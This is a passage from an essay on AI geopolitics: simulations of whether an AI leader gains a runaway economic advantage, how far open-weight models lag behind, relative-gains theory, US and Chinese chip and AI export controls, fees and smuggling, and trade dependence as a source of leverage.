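- capital, or their other buildings and equipment.

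Each gap in the model is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap. For example, a technology gap of 0.4 and a deployment gap of 0.3 add up to an income gap of 0.7, which makes the leader twice as rich. If investment responds slowly, the same gaps make the leader only 63 per cent richer at first, because it has not yet built the extra capital that its better technology can use.

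The gaps feed one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use gives developers data and experience that help them improve it. In the other direction, the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of easy places to use AI. If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start is over, two equations describe the contest:

- yearly change in the technology gap = b × deployment gap − a × technology gap
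- yearly change in the deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap

Here a and d are the rates at which the two gaps close by themselves, b is how much wider use improves the technology, and c is how much better technology widens use. When a and d are positive, the gaps keep growing if

b × c > a × d

Suppose both gaps are 1 and a and d are both 0.2. If b and c are 0.1, each gap shrinks at 0.1 a year. If b and c are 0.3, each gap grows at 0.1 a year, even though the follower copies as quickly as before. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

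When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over. The leader spends some of its higher income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps each close at a rate of 0.2 a year and b is 0.5. Under Sytsma's condition for this loop, the lead then keeps growing if the leader's extra hardware investment is around 6 per cent of GDP a year. The model allows values from 0.3 per cent, roughly what the world was spending in 2025, to 10 per cent, a wartime effort.

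The most powerful loop is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. This makes the parameter *a* negative in the equations, so the technology gap widens by itself. Within the ranges Sytsma used, the lead then doesn't fade, whatever values the other parameters take.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and following the two economies for 20 years.

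| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below hundredfold | Leader becomes 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
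| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about 20 to 24 per cent of runs and grows to a hundredfold income gap in 39 to 62 per cent. If two countries start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to be a hundred times richer after 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap is still growing after 20 years, but the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer.

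### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The percentages are shares of model runs, and they depend on the inputs Sytsma chose. Nobody has good measurements of most of the important inputs, so Sytsma drew values evenly from very wide ranges. That is a reasonable way to find out what could happen, but the shares would be probabilities only if every value in a range were equally likely. The results therefore don't show that a decisive economic advantage has about an even chance of occurring.

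The choice matters most for the intelligence explosion. Sytsma let the technology gap change at rates ranging from closing at 0.3 a year to widening at 0.5 a year. The gap widens in five-eighths of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs include an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. The gap grew that large in about 78 per cent of the runs with an explosion, but in only 5 to 6 per cent of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. The lead faded in more than half of the runs without an explosion.

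These two figures are more informative than the overall range. If advances in AI speed up further AI research in the leading country and its rivals can't keep up, the model nearly always produces a growing lead, and usually an enormous one. Otherwise, it rarely produces an enormous lead. We can't determine from the model which of these situations we are in.

The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma started from software progress of about 1.4 a year, or a doubling every six months, and supposed that automated research would make it four times as fast, so the leader's extra progress is three times 1.4. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which gives 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. The share that survives copying is what people disagree about, and if it were zero, the result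 would be zero.

The ranges for b and c run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma describes these effects as "entirely without empirical precedent". If a and d are 0.2 and hardware is plentiful, 83 per cent of the possible pairs of b and c satisfy the condition for a growing lead. If the ranges stopped at 0.2, no pairs would. In the model, gaps can also widen without limit, but Sytsma accepts that catching up may get easier as a follower falls further behind, in which case the lead would level off at some very large size.

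Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace any worker and that its developers keep it under control. The results therefore describe what would happen after several other things had gone well, and Sytsma says they are not a forecast.

The simulations also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Restricting the leader's chips and its ability to expand its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the runs with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective. Acting earlier helped in both cases. A shorter summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without.

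It isn't obvious how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict that rival's access to chips. In the real contest, the restrictions have come from the United States, which already leads. In the model, the follower uses such controls to stop a runaway lead, while in Davidson's argument the leader uses them to create one.

### What trade would change

The two economies in Sytsma's model make a single identical good and do not trade goods or services with each other, so the model probably overstates the income gap between them. In Samuelson's two-good example, Home also gains when Abroad gets better at making its export, because the price falls. If Abroad becomes 100 times better at making that good, real income in both countries rises from 100 to 1,000, so Abroad's technological lead gives it no lead in income.

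That is the most favourable case for the follower, because AGI would also make the leader better at producing what the follower sells. But a model with only one good can't include this sharing.

Trade might also widen the technology gap. Sytsma points out that a follower that can buy the leader's AI has less reason to develop its own. The follower would be better off while the leader kept selling, but further behind if the leader stopped. Adding trade to the model should therefore narrow the income gap, but it could strengthen or weaken the feedback loops.

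### How quickly AI spreads

There is now fairly good evidence on how quickly other developers catch up with the best AI models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

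Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same four-month figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

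The lag is longer for some abilities. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months for offensive hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap has broadly held since then. In the institute's newest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

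These figures probably understate the lag somewhat. Raschka notes that companies have better models in private than the ones they sell. Developers can also prepare for well-known tests, deliberately or not. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since. The British institute's figures suggest that the gap in hacking has narrowed instead. All of these estimates are under a year.

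A lag of a few months could matter a great deal if progress became much faster. If the leader's technology doubles in quality every year, a follower four months behind has technology 79 per cent as good. If it doubles every month, the same follower's technology is about 6 per cent as good. The lag itself would depend on whether copying sped up as much as inventing. Engineers who took a product apart at human speed would learn how to make something already obsolete. Followers would have AI to help them, but during an intelligence explosion a system a few months old might be far worse than the leader's. On the other hand, a copier starts with clues the inventor didn't have, and competing companies in the leading country might sell everyone access to nearly their best systems. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 can't settle this, because AI was not yet improving at the speed of an intelligence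 explosion.

Models also spread far more easily than the hardware needed to run them. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights. So Moonshot had nearly closed the technology gap, but a hardware gap was limiting its sales. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, though that is only about 3 per cent of what Nvidia now earns in a quarter.

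Hardware is also the part of Sytsma's model that can produce a lasting lead without an intelligence explosion. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability, because AI revenue pays for further investment. This is similar to Sytsma's hardware loop. A Chinese company might match each American model within months but earn too little to pay for the next one. Chinese government support makes that less likely, and American companies can't assume that their own revenue will keep up with their spending.

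Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to doubt a runaway lead. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will be only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to change so that such benefits arrive sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier made a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

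If Kapoor and colleagues are right that slow institutions limit how fast AI is deployed, output in the leading country could not double every year, let alone every week, however good its models were. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a country that was behind would have time to adopt them. But a country that reformed its hospitals, courts and building rules faster than its rivals could gain a substantial lead in deployment without a lead in technology.

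Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously and have begun to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This is useful evidence that AI cannot yet do AI research alone, but weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion in Sytsma's sense, which requires only that better AI speeds up research enough to outpace rivals' copying. AI could speed up research that much by running experiments and writing code while people choose the questions.

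The disagreement with Davidson is partly about whether a new economy would have to pass through the old institutions. Robots could build more robots in the desert without many changes at hospitals or courts, though they would still need land, energy and permission. Nobody has yet built such an economy, so for now the experience of earlier technologies favours Kapoor and colleagues.

### Poorer, or only relatively smaller

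Even a runaway lead doesn't necessarily make the follower poorer. In Davidson's equation, the smaller economy grows from 40 to 100 while its share of the total falls from 40 to 14 per cent. Sytsma's model tracks only the ratio between the two incomes, so a hundredfold gap could mean that the leader's income has risen 200-fold while the follower's has doubled, or that the leader's has risen 50-fold while the follower's has halved.

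Suppose instead that, in Samuelson's example, Abroad becomes 100 times better at making both goods, as it might with AGI, while Home doesn't improve. Abroad is now so large that its costs set world prices, and a unit of good 2 costs a quarter of a unit of good 1. Home still makes 200 units of good 1. It keeps 100 and trades the rest for 400 units of good 2, so its real income is √(100 × 400) = 200. Abroad's is 5,000. Home is twice as rich as before, although its share of the two countries' total income has fallen from half to less than 4 per cent.

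Some followers would do worse than this. A leader growing that fast would need enormous amounts of energy and minerals, and would bid up their prices. Exporting countries would gain, but importing countries could become poorer in absolute terms. A monopoly on AI could also leave customers with very little of the benefit, as Athey and Scott Morton showed. The example also measures only a country's total income, which could rise while most of its workers lost their wages.

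The greater danger for Home is that Abroad might stop trading. Home's real income would then fall from 200 to 50, half of what it had before Abroad's breakthrough. Davidson is right that a leader that blocks trade to protect its lead also makes itself poorer, at least while it still depends on foreign factories. By this stage of the example, however, Abroad gets the same prices with or without Home, so it would lose nothing by cutting Home off.

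## When trade that enriches both sides weakens one

In Samuelson's example, both countries' real incomes rose from 100 to 141 when Abroad doubled its productivity in the good it exports. Home's finance minister would welcome the gain, but its defence minister might worry about how Abroad would use its extra income. Krugman allowed for this worry when he conceded that countries compete for power. In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued at length about how often such worries should stop two countries from making a deal that benefits both.

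### Who gains more

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist scholar of international relations, wrote in 1979 that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" If one state gains twice as much as another from a deal, it may use the extra gain to damage or destroy the other state.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this to criticize colleagues who were more hopeful about cooperation. He called states "defensive positionalists" because, with no world government to protect them from one another, they fear being overtaken even if they do not want to rise above others. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it much richer because its partner would gain even more.

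Some of Grieco's evidence concerned friendly countries. He cited studies suggesting that Europe's first attempt at monetary union broke down in the 1970s partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. His opponents accepted that such worries exist but thought them less common than he did. Charles Lipson expected them only where security was at stake, while Robert Keohane expected them only over things like status, which one country can gain only if another loses it.

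### A rule for refusing a good deal

Suppose a government values a deal at its own gain minus k times its rival's gain, where k is the harm it expects from each unit the rival gains. If k is 0, it cares only about its absolute gain.

Suppose a deal would gain country A 10 and country B 8, and A subtracts k for each unit B gains. The deal's net value to A is then 10 − 8k. At k = 0.5 that is 6, so A accepts. The net value falls to zero at k = 10/8 = 1.25, and above that A refuses, even though it would gain more than B.

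Now suppose a third country would sell B a substitute worth 6 to B if A refused. A's sale then adds only 2 to what B would have anyway, so the sale is worth 10 − 2k to A, and A refuses only if k exceeds 5. A would have to fear B four times as much as before to justify refusing, because it would give up 10 to deprive B of 2.

B has to agree too. If it uses the same rule, it values the original deal at 8 − 10k and refuses it if its own k exceeds 0.8. When both governments have a k above 1, no division of the gains will be acceptable to both.

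Grieco's own formula instead subtracts k times the gap between the two gains from a state's own gain, so A would always accept the deal above, because the gap is in its favour. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula is more permissive than Grieco seems to have intended. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts although its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had not considered what would happen without the deal. A state may resent how much an ally gains from their alliance and still join it if the alternative is conquest by a common enemy.

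For AI chips, the simpler rule is the better guide, because a chip that a rival can use to build weapons is equally dangerous whether or not the seller gained more from the sale than the buyer.

### Many rivals, and the cost of war

In one of two replies to Grieco published in 1991, Duncan Snidal argued that concern about relative gains fades as the number of states grows. In a simple version, A compares itself with the average of its rivals. If A has eight rivals and the deal gives B 8 and the others nothing, the average gain is 1. The deal is then worth 10 − k to A, so A refuses only if k exceeds 10. If A refused, it would give up its gain on the seven rivals outside the deal.

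The two sides debated this in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. For AI, how much the result applies depends on the country. A medium-sized country has many competitors and little reason to focus on any one of them. But American officials give nearly all the weight to China, so having other rivals does little to reduce their concern about relative gains.

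Powell (1991) gave the other reply in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. In Powell's model, states care only about how well off they end up, and they worry about a partner's larger gain only when the partner might use force. Suppose A and B each start with 10, and a deal would give A 4 and B 8. Suppose also that the richer side wins any war and takes everything the loser has. After the deal, A has 14 and B has 18. If war would cost B 20, B has no reason to attack, so A takes the deal. If war would cost B only 5, B would attack and A would end up with nothing, so A refuses the deal and keeps its 10, even though its preferences are the same as in the first case.

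*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, concludes from Powell's work that a state's concern for relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are. Researchers had treated that concern as a fixed trait of states.

Powell's argument seems the strongest of the three, and it complicates the case for an AI race. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, a full-scale war between them would be extremely destructive, which should keep k low for most trade. But k would rise sharply if AI could make such a war winnable, as the dominance doctrine holds, or if the two countries might fight a limited war, for example over Taiwan.

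### Trade that pays for weapons

In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield explained how ordinary trade could cause military harm. Trade lets a country get more out of the same workers and land, which frees some of them for military use. The companies that agree on a sale ignore this effect, much as a factory and its customers may ignore the factory's smoke. Gowa and Mansfield called this effect a security externality.

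Suppose a country earns 100 and spends 10 on its army and 90 on everything else. If trade raises its income to 110 and its other spending stays the same, it can double the army's budget. A neighbour that expects to fight this army has a reason to limit the trade, while an ally has a reason to encourage it, because the larger army helps to defend both. So k can be negative for an ally. At k = −0.5, the original deal is worth 10 + 4 = 14 to A.

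Grieco thought that k stays above zero even between allies, so the two theories make different predictions. Gowa and Mansfield tested theirs on 80 years of trade data, starting in 1905. They found that allies traded more with each other, and the effect was large and statistically significant. It was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several. They argued that alliances last longer in a two-power world, so a government can be more confident that it will not one day face the army it helped to pay for.

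Later studies weakened the finding. Allies may trade more because they have similar governments or interests, rather than because of the alliance. *The Political Determinants of International Trade* (Morrow, Siverson and Tabares, 1998) examined trade between the major powers from 1907 to 1990 and took these influences into account. Pairs of democracies and pairs with shared interests traded more, but alliances did not consistently increase trade. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003) also described the earlier results as inconsistent, and looked at defence pacts in particular to explain why.

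The arithmetic suggests one reason the effect is hard to find. Suppose a rival spends 5 per cent of any extra income on weapons. For k to reach 1.25, each dollar it spends on weapons would have to cost the other side $25 to counter (0.05 × 25 = 1.25), which is implausible for most weapons. Extra income from trade in shoes or soya beans is therefore a poor reason to stop the trade, even with an adversary, unless the rival is preparing for war and putting far more of its income into arms.

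Advanced chips raise a more direct concern because the rival's armed forces can use the chips themselves, for instance to run AI that plans attacks or breaks into networks. We can infer very little about such goods from a failure to find a strong alliance effect in total trade.

### Four years of chip controls

The Biden administration introduced chip controls in October 2022. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), it wanted as large a lead over China as possible in critical technologies, which is a relative gain by definition. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the controls' purpose as constraining both the military and the commercial systems of potential adversaries. The direct military use of chips justifies constraining only the military systems. To justify holding back a rival's commercial systems,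 a government has to believe that the rival's growth is itself dangerous.

Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the rules. The second Trump administration blocked it anyway, then changed its mind after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American designs. In August 2025, the government agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

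China, B in the rule, was less enthusiastic than the sellers and refused the deal. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that America wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), this so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

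In December 2025, Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent share for the US government. The following month, the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would reject them. The H200s travelled through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

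Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) also reported his testimony in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. American reluctance doesn't seem to be the main reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

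China was also issuing its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries. Each company was understood to have American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

The arrangement then stalled on the American side. The US government issued new export rules on 16 November, and a day later Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. This put the future of the licensing agreement in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped even though the government had approved the sales, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops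 Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company's chair, Harvey Jones, blamed "national security dynamics" for major changes in its market.

### What a 25 per cent fee buys

Charging a fee for a harmful sale is defensible in principle. Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms third parties, ideally by the amount of the harm, so that people continue it only when it benefits them more than it harms others. Governments can also use payments to even out the gains from a deal. Grieco mentioned that Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to attract Norway to a proposed economic union.

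The effect of a chip fee depends on who ends up paying it. Nvidia keeps about $67 of every $100 in revenue as operating profit. If a chip sold to China earns a similar margin and Nvidia pays the fee, the company keeps $42 and the US Treasury gets $25. America's total gain is still $67, and China gets the same chip at the same price. Nvidia still has a strong incentive to sell, so the fee would do little to reduce the number of chips sold to China.

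If Nvidia can raise its price to cover the fee, Chinese buyers pay it and America gains more. But each chip is still just as useful to the Chinese army. The table applies this to the deal worth 10 to A and 8 to B, with a fee of 2 and harm to A that depends on what B can do with the chips.

| Situation | What the sale adds for A | Harm to A | A refuses if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 10 | 8k | 1.25 |
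| A's company pays the fee | 10 | 8k | 1.25 |
| B pays the fee through a higher price | 12 | 8k | 1.5 |
| Another supplier would give B 6 anyway | 10 | 2k | 5 |
| Another buyer would give A 9 anyway | 1 | 8k | 0.125 |

Even when B pays it, the fee makes only a modest difference. The alternatives open to each side matter far more.

The last row is probably closest to Nvidia's recent position. The company's revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, although very few H200s had reached China by July. While customers elsewhere want more computing power than they can get, Nvidia can usually sell them the chips it does not sell to China. America then loses little by refusing to sell, so even a mild security concern justifies it. This would change if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips left over. Huang's objection is about the longer term. He said in April that conceding the Chinese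 market was "a disservice to our country".

For the fee to offset the harm, the $25 from each $100 of sales would have to buy enough extra security to cancel out what China gains from the chips. Nobody seems to have set the rate that way. The more powerful chip does carry the higher fee, as it would if the fee reflected the danger. But Bauerle Danzman reports that Trump first asked for 20 per cent on the weaker chips and settled for 15 after negotiating with Huang, and she accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". A flat percentage is also the same whether a chip is used to recommend videos or to help design missiles. And if the feared harm is defeat in a war, no plausible fee could make up for it.

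### Smuggling

Chip smuggling is in some ways the worst outcome for the United States. A smuggled chip works as well as a legal one, but the Treasury collects no fee and American officials don't know who has the chip. Nvidia still gets paid, usually by a company in another country. The Chinese buyer pays extra, and much of that goes to the smugglers.

Smuggling doesn't make the controls pointless, because it is expensive and risky, so fewer chips get through. Suppose a Chinese company could buy 100 chips legally but only 30 on the black market. A ban then keeps out 70 chips, so lifting it would add 70, not 100. Smuggling therefore reduces the harm from selling and the benefit from refusing by the same proportion.

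Phenomenal World puts the Chinese black market for restricted chips at $1 billion. Both that figure and the $3 billion of suspected smuggling through Malaysia are small next to Nvidia's sales. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the chips China would like to buy are not getting through. But successful smuggling is hard to measure, so the true figure could be much higher.

Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's R1 model showed the chip controls had failed, because DeepSeek had either built it without banned American chips, which would mean Chinese progress did not need them, or smuggled them in, which would mean the ban did not work. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through companies in Singapore.

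This argument leaves out a third possibility, that the controls made progress slower and more expensive without stopping it. DeepSeek might have achieved more with more chips. A shortage of computing capacity, such as Moonshot's, may not show up in a comparison of the best models, but it limits how many people, companies and army units can use them.

### Chinese substitutes

China can also make its own chips, as in the "another supplier" row of the table. Nvidia once had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. By 2025, Chinese companies had about 41 per cent, Y. Tony Yang wrote in Asia Times. Yang thinks the controls have slowed China's most advanced work for now, but have also driven a national effort to become self-sufficient.

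Suppose American chips are worth 8 a year to B, and B's own chips are worth 3 in the first year of a ban. The ban gives B's chipmakers a captive market, so their chips are worth 5 in the second year, 7 in the third and 9 from then on. Without the ban, B would have kept buying American chips worth 8 a year. B therefore loses 5, 3 and 1 in the first three years, a total of 9, and gains 1 every year after that. A also loses its profit on the sales.

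These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly Chinese chips will improve. China might also have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls. Bauerle Danzman notes that it has spent decades on its chip industry because it expected the United States to use its dominant position coercively. China's decisions to discourage purchases of the H20 and to license imports of the H200 suggest that it would not have stayed dependent for long. If so, Chinese chipmaking would have grown even with American sales, and the ban is responsible for only part of its growth.

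The evidence on innovation is mixed too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, cites a warning that the controls could become less effective over time as China tries to design around them. It also cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have to learn to do more with fewer chips. A study of thirty firms by the think tank CSIS found no harm to innovation, but the World Bank study that Aaronson described found harm in both countries.

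*Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that the value of the controls "depends entirely on what that temporary advantage delivers for national security". In the example, a ban could be worth far more than the lost sales if those three years decide who leads in a technology that then improves itself, as in Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion. But if AI develops more gradually, the United States will have given up profits and helped create a competitor for Nvidia.

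### The same control against an ally

One can tell a security measure from a commercial one by imagining it applied to an ally. Refusing to sell H200s to Britain would make no sense, because it would lose money and weaken a country that fights alongside the United States. The reason for refusing to sell them to China must therefore be security. A 25 per cent fee on sales to Britain would be unfriendly but could be just as profitable as one on sales to China, which suggests the fee is mainly for collecting rents.

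Restricting chip sales to friendly countries is justified when they may pass the chips on to China. The Biden administration required a technology company in the United Arab Emirates to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and accept strict security conditions before it could buy advanced chips. Those conditions fit the aim of keeping the chips from China.

Biden's officials also drew up a worldwide three-tier system that gave countries such as South Korea the easiest access to advanced chips. This is roughly the policy that Gowa and Mansfield's theory implies. The Trump administration withdrew the system in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and has since negotiated with countries one by one. The Emirates got access to 500,000 advanced chips a year. According to Bauerle Danzman, South Korea now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres.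 Such investment does nothing to stop chips in South Korea from reaching China, so this condition looks like a price for access rather than a security measure.

American controls on AI models have been closer to the theory. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government was requiring a licence before foreigners could use one company's specialised model, and that on 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners. An exemption for partners makes sense if the worry is what an adversary would do with the model.

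Allies matter as sellers too. If the Netherlands or Japan sold China the machines for making advanced chips, China would have another source of supply, and American restrictions would achieve much less. The Netherlands tightened its controls in April 2025, although nearly 30 per cent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up such sales while the United States lets its own companies sell for a fee. The fee raises revenue for the US Treasury but puts the cooperation of other governments at risk, which its supporters tend to overlook.

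### China's draft controls

China has now proposed its own controls. The draft of 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

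The draft would do very little to weaken the American military. The United States has better models of its own, so in the terms of the rule it has another supplier, and losing access to a Chinese model would do it almost no harm. The exemptions also leave open the easiest ways to get one. Anyone, including an army, can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The draft would do more to keep unpublished know-how in China while Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign users. A government might want that whoever the buyer was, so the comparison with an ally suggests that the purpose is largely commercial, or is to slow the spread of technology in general. However, the commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. The comparison is less reliable for judging that aim, because criminals can misuse a model as easily in a friendly country as in a hostile one.

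China's licensing decisions will be better evidence of its motives than the list. If it approves exports to companies in Pakistan, a close partner, but refuses the same technology to companies in California, it will be treating AI exports as a security externality, much as the United States does with chips. If it refuses both, it is more likely to be protecting its companies' know-how.

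## Dependence on foreign AI as a source of pressure

China's draft controls would do Americans little harm because they have other AI to use. Most countries have no leading AI company of their own, so a foreign government might be able to cut them off from models they use every day. The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explained how this kind of power arises. His main example was Nazi Germany, which had become such an important trading partner for the small countries of south-eastern Europe that they could hardly risk offending it. Economists mostly ignored the book when it came out, according to the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, but it has recently become influential.

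Trade can strengthen a country by supplying its army, which is one of the worries behind chip controls. Hirschman also described an "influence effect", in which a country gains power over a trading partner because it can threaten to stop trading. In Samuelson's original example, each country would lose 50 if trade stopped, so neither can threaten the other very convincingly. But once Abroad is 100 times better at making both goods, Home would lose 150 and Abroad nothing, so Abroad can demand concessions worth up to 150 to Home.

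Economists cite the gains from trade as evidence that nations are not rivals. Hirschman accepted those gains but saw a danger in them, because the more Home gains from trade, the more it would lose if that trade stopped.

How much a country would lose also depends on how soon it could find a replacement. Suppose foreign AI is worth 10 a month to a country and earns its supplier 4 a month. If the supplier cuts the country off and a replacement takes a year, the country loses 120 over that year and the supplier loses 48. If the country can switch after one month to a substitute worth 8, it loses 10 in the first month and 2 in each of the next eleven, or 32. The supplier still loses 48, so its threat is less convincing, although a very large economy might accept that loss to get what it wants from a small one.

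### Control of a hub

Hirschman wrote mainly about what one country can do to another through the trade between them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks that serve much of the world. New users tend to join the network that already has the most users, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

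Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions.

In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them. The subpoenas were especially hard to refuse because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the records to trace terrorists' money.

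The chokepoint came into use in 2012, when the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, including the central bank. If America and Europe had closed only their own markets, Iran could have turned to banks elsewhere, but those banks used SWIFT too. Iran made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks and won it in the eventual deal. Iran was also under other sanctions, so it is hard to know how much the disconnection contributed to its willingness to negotiate.

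Farrell and Newman also found limits to this kind of power. A state needs suitable laws as well as a hub. The United States collected a great deal of data from its internet companies, but it had few legal tools for making them cut off other countries, and it thought an open internet served its interests. Some markets, such as oil, have too many sellers for anyone to control. Using a chokepoint also encourages others to build a way around it. When SWIFT dropped Iranian banks again in 2018, this time against the EU's wishes, Germany's foreign minister began to talk about separate European payment channels. Such alternatives can become chokepoints too, as SWIFT did after it was created to escape dependence on one American bank.

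### Fable and Mythos

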